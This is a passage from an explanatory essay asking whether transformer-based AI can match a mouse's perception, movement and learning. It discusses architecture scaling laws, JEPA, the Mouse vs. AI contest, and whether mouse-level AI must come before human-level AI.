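Other researchers are trying to avoid slow retraining. In February 2026, Sakana AI released Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of changes to a language model's parameters. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited it as evidence that models are catching up with human learning. Byrnes thought it was a cool idea but didn't consider it continual learning, which he defines as requiring new knowledge to keep building on what was learned before.

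Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Amodei said in the February interview that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One idea he mentioned was a longer prompt, which is close to scale alone, while Doc-to-LoRA and Sutton's agents depend on new ways of learning.

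## Does matching a mouse need a different architecture?

Critics who think language models learn in the wrong way often say that AI needs a new architecture. Strictly, "architecture" means the design of the network. But people also use the word for the training objective, which is what the network learns to predict or achieve, and for the whole system around the network, including its notes and tools.

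| What a developer changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Network design | Replacing the transformer with a network that reads one token at a time |
| Training objective | Predicting a summary of the next video frame instead of the next word |
| Surrounding system | Letting the model keep notes or hand walking over to a separate controller |

Matching a mouse might require changing only one of these. For instance, the notes that models kept in the radial arm maze are part of the surrounding system and did not change the transformer.

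### What a better network design can do

Suppose that a network's prediction error falls with its training compute C as

L = A × C^(−a)

where L leaves out the error that no amount of training can remove. If a new design lowers A, it is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Take a = 0.05 and a design that cuts A by 10%. The old design can still reach the same error, but it needs (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8, times the compute, whether the model is tiny or enormous.

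If a new design raises a, its advantage grows with scale. Suppose that two designs do equally well at 10^15 operations, and that we measure C in units of that amount. The old design has a = 0.05 and the new one has a = 0.06. To match the new design, the old one needs an amount of compute C′ for which

C′^(−0.05) = C^(−0.06), so C′ = C^1.2 = C × C^0.2

The new design therefore multiplies the value of compute by C^0.2.

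| Operations used by the new design | C | Operations needed by the old design |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | the same |
| 10^20 | 10^5 | 10 times as many |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 3 × 10^8 | 50 times as many |
| 10^25 | 10^10 | 100 times as many |

In both cases, more compute can make up for the worse design, though it may cost more than anyone can pay. A new design is strictly necessary only if the old one's performance levels off before it is good enough. So critics who say that a transformer can't match a mouse need to show that its performance levels off below the mouse's, not just that another design is more efficient.

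### How far the transformer pulled ahead

Before the transformer was introduced in 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory. The most widely used kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory).

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs on the same web text and fitted the formula above to each. They found a = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. They put the gap at about 77 times for the compute developers used in 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimate that even an early version of the transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage.

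*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the transformer's advantage as a single number, about 7, from 103 transformers and 127 other models. If the exponents differ, no single number can be right at every scale.

The 2023 figure is uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and extrapolating so far beyond that turns a small error in an exponent into a huge error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the innovations they studied, but when they varied the gap between the exponents by a quarter, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

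Later improvements to the transformer have had much less effect on the exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the main changes made since 2017, it moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. These changes mostly lowered A. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a more recent example, an extra type of layer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model with these layers matched the ordinary model's best score on a broad multiple-choice exam after about 30% less training text, which makes each token about 1.4 times as useful. This gain is much smaller than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

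Gundlach and colleagues fitted about the same minimum error for the LSTM and the transformer, so there is no sign that the LSTM would have levelled off earlier on text, though it needed far more compute to improve. But a design that raises the exponent again could be easy to overlook. If we extend their two curves backwards, they cross at around 10^13 operations, and below that the LSTM would have won, so a researcher with little compute might test the transformer's successor today and reject it.

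These figures are for text prediction, though, and the best architecture for text may not be the best one for running along a branch.

### Recurrence and the cost of a long life

Brains are recurrent, meaning their signals loop back and keep circulating after the input has gone. Jacob Cannell considers the lack of true recurrence one of the transformer's weaknesses. He expects fixing it to make models more efficient, but not to cause a sudden jump in what they can do.

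The best argument for recurrence is the amount of computation a transformer needs to remember a long life. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the comparisons. At one picture a second, a mouse's two-year life comes to about 16 billion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^20 pairs. If each synapse carries one signal a second, the mouse's whole brain performs only about 3 × 10^19 operations in its life, and a transformer needs many operations for each pair. A recurrent network does the same amount of work for every token, however long it has been running.

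*Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) compares this problem with the wiring of large brains. Across 59 mammal species, long-distance wiring grows faster than the tissue that does the computing. In primates, larger brains have a smaller share of neurons with long-range connections. The paper likens this to transformers that compare each token with only some of the earlier ones, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs while keeping the transformer.

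The drawback of recurrence is that the network must fit everything it has seen into a fixed-size memory. *Physics of Language Models* tested linear models, modern relatives of recurrent networks whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. On small artificial tasks, they were slower than transformers to learn to chain several facts together. This difference did not show up in ordinary training, because even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, no design could reliably combine two facts without writing out the steps.

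### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI, a start-up that raised a reported $1 billion. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's view that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. For video, it works like this:

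1. An encoder, a network that compresses its input, turns the frames so far into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder also turns the frames that come next into a list of numbers.
3. A third network, the predictor, tries to calculate the second list from the first. In a robot, it also takes the movement that the robot is about to make.
4. The training program adjusts the networks to make the prediction closer.

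This can fail if the encoder gives every video the same list, because the prediction is then always perfect but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this representation collapse and describes methods that prevent it by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the lists informative.

The reason not to predict pixels is that most of them don't matter. Nobody can predict how every blade of grass in a field will move, and a mouse doesn't need to. An encoder can leave out the grass and keep what matters to the mouse, such as an owl. Words, however, leave out too much, including most of the physical detail.

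The best-known result is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a model from Meta that learned from video and could then control a robot arm in unfamiliar places. According to *World Models* (2026), the model trained on more than a million hours of internet video, about 57 mouse lifetimes, but fewer than 62 hours of robot video. It received no rewards and did not practice the particular tasks, which were mostly grasping and moving things. The researchers supplied the intermediate goals.

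Predicting summaries also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the robot version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. Even 16 seconds is very slow for an animal.

LeCun and Randall Balestriero also tested the approach on text in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). They measured how closely text models and vision models match in which things they represent as similar. One measure takes a captioned picture, finds the ten items closest to it in each model, and counts how many appear on both lists. Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models, scored between 0.118 and 0.130 from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and 0.154, or about one and a half shared items out of ten, at 72 billion. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored higher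 than all of these Qwen2.5 models.

This is good evidence that the objective can matter more than size, because the JEPA also beat next-token prediction on the same texts. But a JEPA learns by matching two views of the same thing, and the advantage disappeared when the views were badly chosen. Agreement with a vision model also doesn't show that a model could find food.

Other JEPA results have been less impressive. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes two small models that both failed all 50 attempts at a simulated task with two cubes. According to the paper, they failed because they were too small for the test to mean much. On another task, however, a larger encoder reduced planning success to about 3%, though it may have needed longer training.

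Despite its name, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is mainly a training objective. The encoders in these planning experiments were transformers. So if LeCun succeeded with video, that would count against text prediction, but it would fit the other-data claim.

### Building in the parts of a brain

A mouse's brain has specialised parts. The hippocampus helps the mouse remember places and events, the cerebellum helps coordinate its movements, and the basal ganglia help it choose between actions. Some researchers want AI to have an equivalent of each part.

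The basal ganglia are the best case for learning from the brain. In the 1980s Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects its forecast of future reward whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than expected. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system, which sends signals to the basal ganglia, seems to do the same thing. The news site Transformer goes further and calls it the same algorithm. But AI researchers can use the method as a training rule in almost any network without building artificial basal ganglia.

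Werbos and Wack think the brain's design matters more than this. In their theory, the cortex alternates between a forward pass, which computes, and a backward pass, which carries corrections, while the thalamus provides the timing. Werbos helped test this on recordings of neurons that fire in cycles of about 153 milliseconds. A mirror image of the first half of each cycle matched the second half with about a third less error than a repeat did. If this holds up, awake brains may run something like the backward pass that a language model uses only in training. So far the evidence comes from one set of recordings.

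Some AI systems already pair a slow language model with a fast network trained on movement, which serves as a rough equivalent of the cerebellum. GPT-6 Astra worked with π0.5 in this way. This pairing changes the system around the language model, and both networks can be transformers.

The evidence from rodents for a separate memory component is mixed. The Caltech group's mutant mice, which had no hippocampus or neocortex, still learned a labyrinth, although they took longer. Werbos and Wack recount an older experiment in which Karl Lashley removed pieces of rats' cortex to find out where they stored a learned skill. The more he removed, the more the skill suffered, regardless of which piece he took. A machine may not need a copy of each part of a brain, although neither result means that the parts are interchangeable.

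The obvious experiment would be to train a plain transformer and a network with brain-like parts on the same data with the same compute, and test both on a list of mouse tasks. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

### Is a mouse brain a small human brain?

Cannell argues that all mammals share one brain design and differ mainly in size, which would mean that scaling has already worked once, in evolution. He says that a mouse's brain has all the main components of a human's, only smaller, and that the brain repeats the same simple circuits for everything from sight to mathematics. Whales, elephants and some birds also became good at solving problems as their brains grew. In his view, people are different because language lets each generation learn from all the earlier ones.

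An opponent in the same online debate replied that design obviously matters, because nobody could match a language model's performance with a network that connects every unit to every other, at least at any realistic size. So, on this view, evolution had to find a good design before scaling could help. Another participant pointed to an experiment in which young mice learned several tasks faster after researchers put human glial cells, which support neurons, into their brains. Cannell admitted he wouldn't have predicted this, but he suspected that the cells used more energy and wasn't convinced that the mice had become smarter in general.

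Werbos and Wack take the opposite view from Cannell. They divide brains into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, the group that includes whales and dolphins) and argue that no lineage reached a higher level by adding more of the same. Their evidence includes:

- **Learning.** The psychologist M. E. Bitterman gave animals a choice in which the rewarded option kept switching. Rats got better at coping with each switch, and fish never did.
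- **Wiring.** Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the volume of long-distance wiring in rodents, but only about doubles it in primates.
- **Cells.** In nine of ten mammal species, larger neurons have more densely packed ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current. Human neurons break the rule, which may save energy for long-distance connections.

It is hard to tell which of these differences matter for intelligence. Cannell could accept the wiring figures and call the wiring a better way to scale up the same design. Bitterman found a difference between rats and fish, which doesn't contradict Cannell's claim about mammals.

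The dispute is mostly about how to get from a mouse to a person, and less about how a transformer could match a mouse. Werbos and Wack are more encouraging on the second question, because they write that most current AI already replicates the rodent architecture. They describe a rodent as an animal that learns by reinforcement from its own experience and can't learn by watching others. That description fits a game-playing program quite well, but a language model starts by learning from what people have written.

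Cannell's argument also supports scale alone less than it seems to. If evolution scaled up the mammal brain successfully, that shows that the mammal design scales, but a transformer has a different design. Cannell himself said that GPT-4 was missing a few main components that intelligent brains use for planning.

### The Mouse vs. AI contest

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest that allowed researchers to compare network designs on a task that real mice had done. A thirsty mouse, with its head held still, ran on a foam ball floating on air while three screens showed a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and moving shadows. It had five seconds to reach a grey object about as bright as its surroundings, and it received a few drops of water if it succeeded. Mice took about 13 sessions to learn the task, and trained mice usually succeeded in more than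 70% of trials.

The AI systems moved through the same landscape, seeing it in greyscale images of 86 by 155 pixels. They trained by reinforcement learning in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested them in both conditions and with three visual disturbances they had kept secret. Each system's score was the average of its mean success rate and its success rate in its worst condition.

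Pham and colleagues, who won, had first tried deeper and more elaborate networks.

| Vision network | Mean success | Worst condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 81.0% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| 4 layers | 91.4% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| 2 layers | 94.2% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| 2 layers with a gate | 95.6% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| 2 layers with a gate and normalisation | 96.8% | 94.0% | 95.4% |

The gate lets the network turn individual features up or down. Normalisation rescales the image so that changes in overall brightness have less effect. It raised the score far more than the gate did. Training on artificially altered images, a common way to make vision more robust, cut the 4-layer network's score from 87.7% to 59.8%. Adding an LSTM to give the system a memory didn't help either. The best version scored 89.9%, compared with 91.6% for the plain 2-layer network.

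The second part of the contest measured how well each network's internal activity matched the mouse's brain. The organisers fed the mouse's view into the trained network, then used a linear formula to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse's visual cortex from the network's activity. The score was the average correlation between predicted and actual neural activity. No one could use brain data to train the network itself.

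Pham and colleagues also won this part, but with a network of 16 layers and 17.8 million parameters. It scored 0.1517, while a simple 2-layer network with 1.4 million parameters scored 0.1451. They conclude that matching a brain takes more capacity than behaving robustly. That may be true, but the gap is only 0.0066, and most of it could come from which version of the deep network they chose, since versions trained for different lengths of time scored between 0.1467 and 0.1517. The scores are correlations, and a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

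Pham and colleagues say the deep network succeeds because the visual cortex builds rich features in a hierarchy, one stage after another. An earlier study of mice, *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization of Mouse Visual Cortex* (2019), found that most visual areas work more in parallel.

The contest shows that a network can be very good at a mouse's task without being the best match for a mouse's brain. The winning team didn't try a transformer, so the result is not evidence against transformers. The contest also tested only one short task, in which the target was always in view at the start. A task that required remembering where food was yesterday might favor a very different network.

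### Tasks that transformers have taken over

Defenders of the transformer can point out that people have often been wrong to expect a task to need a special design. In the late 1980s, LeCun built the convolutional network, which was designed for images and scans the whole picture with the same small filters. The contest winners used one, and so do many phone cameras. But transformers now handle images too, without a separate vision network. They also transcribe speech and control robot arms, and the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra outscored the robot-trained networks on RoboDojo.

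Researchers have repeatedly built their own ideas about thinking into programs, and simpler methods with more computing power have eventually done better. Sutton calls this general pattern the Bitter Lesson. Such a method will probably also do better than a program with a separate module for a mouse's memory or sense of direction.

This is a strong reply, but it supports the other-data claim much more than the text-only claim. The same transformer design learned to see when trained on pictures and to move when trained on recorded movement. But the transformer was itself once a new design, and it succeeded partly because its inventors changed the network. The leading companies still seem to consider the question open. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's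 inventors, to study new architectures. Both are thinking about human-level AI, though, which may need ideas that matching a mouse doesn't.

To show that matching a mouse requires a different architecture, critics would have to find a mouse ability on which transformers stop improving even with suitable data, practice and enough computing power. The radial arm maze looked like a candidate until newer transformers solved it. Astra still can't turn an object in the hand, but it hasn't had the practice that the networks that can do it had. Lifelong learning may be the best candidate left. New training damages a transformer's old knowledge, but it isn't clear that a different architecture would prevent that.

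## Would mouse-level AI have to come before human-level AI?

Several of the researchers who doubt that language models can match a mouse also think that a machine that could see, move and learn as well as a mouse would be nearly at human level. They think a machine that can't is still far from human level, whatever exams it passes.

The argument that mouse-level AI has to come first could mean two things. One is that mouse-level ability is a prerequisite, so nobody can build a machine that thinks like a person without first building one that copes with the world like a mouse. The other is that a mouse's abilities are harder to build than the ones people have on top of them, in which case the human abilities may well come first. People who make the argument often start with the second claim and conclude the first.

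### The argument from evolutionary time

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, gave a well-known version in his 1991 essay *Intelligence without Representation*. He listed rough dates for the main stages of evolution:

| Stage | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Mammals | 250 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
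| Writing | less than 5,000 |

On these dates, 93% of the time evolution took to produce humans had passed before the first mammals appeared. Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. Hans Moravec had argued much the same in 1988, when he called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

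The 93% figure depends on the starting point. For most of that time there were no animals, and nervous systems appeared only about 600 million years ago. Counting from then, evolution took 350 million years to reach mammals and another 250 million to reach people, so the ratio is 1.4 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. Modern mice also aren't an early stage of human evolution. The two lineages split about 90 million years ago, and mice have kept evolving since.

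Even the time spent on brains may say little about difficulty. Suppose that intelligent life needs two lucky steps, each so unlikely that a planet would normally become uninhabitable before it happened. Only on the rare planets where both happened is there anyone to look back at the dates. If the steps have tiny yearly chances λ₁ and λ₂, the chance that the first happens in year t₁ and the second in some later year t₂ is about

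λ₁ × λ₂

whatever the two years are. All pairs of dates are therefore about equally likely, and each step takes a third of the habitable period on average, even if one is a hundred times less likely than the other. The economist Robin Hanson drew attention to this in the 1990s, building on work by the physicist Brandon Carter. A short final stage is still some evidence that the last step was easy, since a hard one would usually have taken longer. But we can't assume that ten times as many years means ten times the difficulty.

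Engineers also have different tools from evolution, so the history of computing is probably a better guide. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) recalled that the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks, while in the 1960s a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm took hours to find and move a few white blocks, and did so unreliably. Arithmetic is one of the newest human skills and was one of the first that machines mastered. This supports Brooks's view of which abilities are harder but counts against the idea that the harder ones have to come first.

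### The squirrel and the rat

Rich Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only "a small veneer on the surface". He argues that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things out. They get no examples of the correct action in nature, whereas a language model gets one from every word of its training text. Sutton sees human schooling as a late exception that shouldn't be the basis for a theory.

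Patel objected that culture is what makes people special. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who points out that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Hunters copy their elders, whose methods have improved over many generations. Sutton accepted this account but still called it a small thing on top of trial and error.

It is hard to see how the gap between squirrel and human intelligence could be that small. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that people took tens of thousands of years to accumulate the concepts needed to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. A squirrel has a retina but none of those concepts. Sutton himself sometimes rates language more highly. He told Sequoia Capital in an interview that language models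 represent about a quarter of intelligence, which is more than the word "veneer" suggests.

Brodsky quotes Yann LeCun as saying at a Paris summit in February 2025 that researchers can't reproduce the intelligence of a rat or a cat, let alone a person's. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he concluded in the same talk that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there in April that AI systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world, and Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he repeated the rat comparison to BBC News.

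"Completely helpless" is no longer true, because GPT-6 Astra can pick up and place rigid objects with real robots. The rat comparison is more defensible, since nobody has shown a language model learning a dark labyrinth as quickly as a mouse does, or turning an object in its fingers as a mouse turns a seed. But LeCun's conclusion about human-level AI follows from this comparison only if a human-level machine needs a rat's grasp of the physical world. A robot plumber obviously would, but it is disputed whether an AI mathematician or programmer would.

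LeCun's other argument is about data. He says a person would need half a million years to read the text used to train a large model, yet a four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data through the eyes in 16,000 waking hours. This is a good reason to train models on video, as developers now do, but it doesn't show whether rat-level or human-level ability will come first.

### Could an artificial mouse be scaled up?

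One forum commenter predicts that anyone who built an artificial mouse could quite easily scale it up to human intelligence and beyond, because a mouse's brain seems to be a small version of a human's. Another commenter expects AI that can do any mental work within two years of the first complete map of a mammal's brain, or by about 2032 if the mapping takes five years.

Jacob Cannell would agree that mouse and human brains share a design, while Werbos and Wack would not. Even if they do, the forecast depends on how engineers build a mouse-level AI. They might join a hundred small networks like the one that won the robustness part of the Mouse vs. AI contest, each trained on one skill. The result could pass every test on a list of mouse tasks, but there would be no reason to expect a bigger version to learn algebra. A machine that had learned all the skills itself, by the methods a mouse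 uses, would be a much better candidate for scaling.

A brain map might reveal those methods, but the complete wiring map researchers already have of a fruit fly's brain hasn't led to a major advance in AI. The commenter who expects so much from a mammal's brain concedes this, and guesses that the missing insight lies somewhere between a fly and a chimpanzee, probably in a mouse. This guess may be right, because mice are much more closely related to us than flies are.

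### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton's interview in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't have learned this so quickly if it had started by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Karpathy thinks much of what people call learning in animals is the brain maturing, and the rest is fine adjustment of something already powerful. If so, the squirrel is poor evidence that a simple learning method can start from nothing and make sense of the world.

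Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". The resulting models are less like animals than like ghosts, imperfect copies of what people have written.

Sutton thinks this is the wrong place to start. He told Patel that AI researchers have always been able to start with human knowledge and add learning from experience later, but in practice this has always turned out badly because they get locked into the human knowledge. Karpathy illustrates Sutton's view with DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaZero, which trained without any human games, beat AlphaGo, which started from them. But he doubts that we can learn much from Go, since it is a simple, closed game that he compares to a harder tic-tac-toe.

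In a second interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel raised another difficulty. A genome is too small to list a brain's connections, so evolution seems to have passed on a way of learning more than a body of knowledge, while pretraining fills a model with knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining also teaches a model general procedures, such as in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects gets in the way, and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

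If he is right, there is no reason for machines to acquire abilities in the order that animals did. A model that starts from text learns law and algebra early, and balance and foraging later or not at all. Karpathy thinks further training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might stay permanently different and still change the world, as planes did without becoming birds. An airliner can't land on a twig as a sparrow can, and engineers didn't have to solve that problem before building one.

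The results of 2026 fit this picture well. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that year, but language models failed almost every task in Anthropic's tests when they controlled a robot arm directly. When Patel brought up AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, where the consequences can be computed from the assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned. This distinction is fair and helps to explain why the proof came before mouse-level AI. But because the proof came first, mouse-level ability can't be a prerequisite for everything that people do with their minds.

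Mouse-level AI might still have to come before some parts of human-level AI. Patel remarked in the Sutton interview that all mammals seem to learn continually and that AI systems don't. Office workers also need to learn continually, to get better at a job over months and to cope when it changes. If language models never acquire this ability, they could fall short of a mouse and of an office worker for the same reason. This argument is more convincing than the one from evolutionary time because it rests on a particular ability that both animals and workers need. However, saved notes may be enough for office work.

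### Moravec's dates

Moravec put dates on the animal stages, so we can check how well this kind of forecast has done. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of how his forecasts changed, says he estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to detect edges and motion as a retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended the historical fall in the cost of computing, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, added the assumption that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware researchers use.

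| Forecast | Stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* (1988) | Human-level machines | 2028 |
| *Rise of the Robots* (1999) | Lizard-like robots that do simple chores | 2010 |
| *Robot* (1999) | Mouse-like robots | 2020 |
| *Robot* (1999) | Monkey-like robots | 2030 |
| *Rise of the Robots* (1999) | Freely moving robots with human intellect | 2040 |

He was right about the hardware. In 2020 Nvidia began selling a $1,499 graphics card that performs about 35 trillion operations per second. That is more than three times his early estimate for a human brain, at less than a sixth of the price.

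Robots developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he expected the lizard-like machines of 2010 to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By then people could buy a robot that vacuumed, but not one that did all four. The mouse-like robots he expected in 2020 did not arrive either, although he set a fairly low standard for them. They were household machines that had to learn from reward and punishment but did not have to survive in a field as an animal would.

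Moravec also expected robots to acquire reasoning last, in the human-like generation of 2040. But AI can already prove major theorems, while the dusting robot he expected by 2010 still hasn't arrived. His oldest date for human-level machines, 2028, now looks more reasonable for mathematics than 2010 does for housework. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors also started from the brain's computing power, but her date now looks too late, whereas Moravec's robot dates were too early. We may be able to use a brain's computing power to estimate when a machine could have enough hardware, but it is a poor guide to which abilities will arrive first.

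### How much this changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do any desk job by 2035, and a 25% chance that a machine will match a mouse by then. If mouse-level ability is a prerequisite for desk work, the two estimates are inconsistent, because a prerequisite must be at least as likely as whatever depends on it. She would then have to lower the first estimate or raise the second, but she can keep both if mouse-level ability isn't a prerequisite.

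A similar limit returns if the definition of advanced AI includes physical work. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that robots will be able to do a plumber's or a nurse's physical work by 2035 can't give more than a 30% chance to AI being able to do everything people do by that year, however good it gets at proving theorems.

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus show the difference. The first is when a single system will pass a set of tests that need no body, including a conversation, a mathematics exam and a video game. The second is when a system will pass a harder set, which includes using a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. In 2025 the typical forecast was the late 2020s for the first and the early 2030s for the second. The need for a robot explains only part of the gap, since the other tests are harder too.

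Karpathy's forecast leaves out physical work. In October 2025 he told Patel that it would take about a decade to build agents that could do the work of an employee or intern. He based this on his experience of earlier predictions, not on a calculation. He thought agents mainly lacked intelligence, continual learning, and the ability to use computers and handle images and sound. Of these, a mouse is clearly better only at continual learning, so a forecaster can share his doubts about AI without thinking that it needs a body.

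In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Those approaches already included training on images and reinforcement learning, so the respondents were doubting more than scale alone, though critics of scale alone often cite the result. The AAAI didn't ask them whether mouse-level AI had to come first, and the survey came out well before the proofs and robot results of 2026.

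The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. Both versions include physical work, and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how people read the questions. A gap of a few years between two forecasts is therefore weak evidence about how hard physical work is to automate.

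A forecast that leaves out physical work can still matter for robots. Most AI research happens at a computer, and language models already help program robots and design the training for their controllers. If models get much better at this kind of research, AI could do a human researcher's work before any machine matches a mouse, and then build the machine that does.
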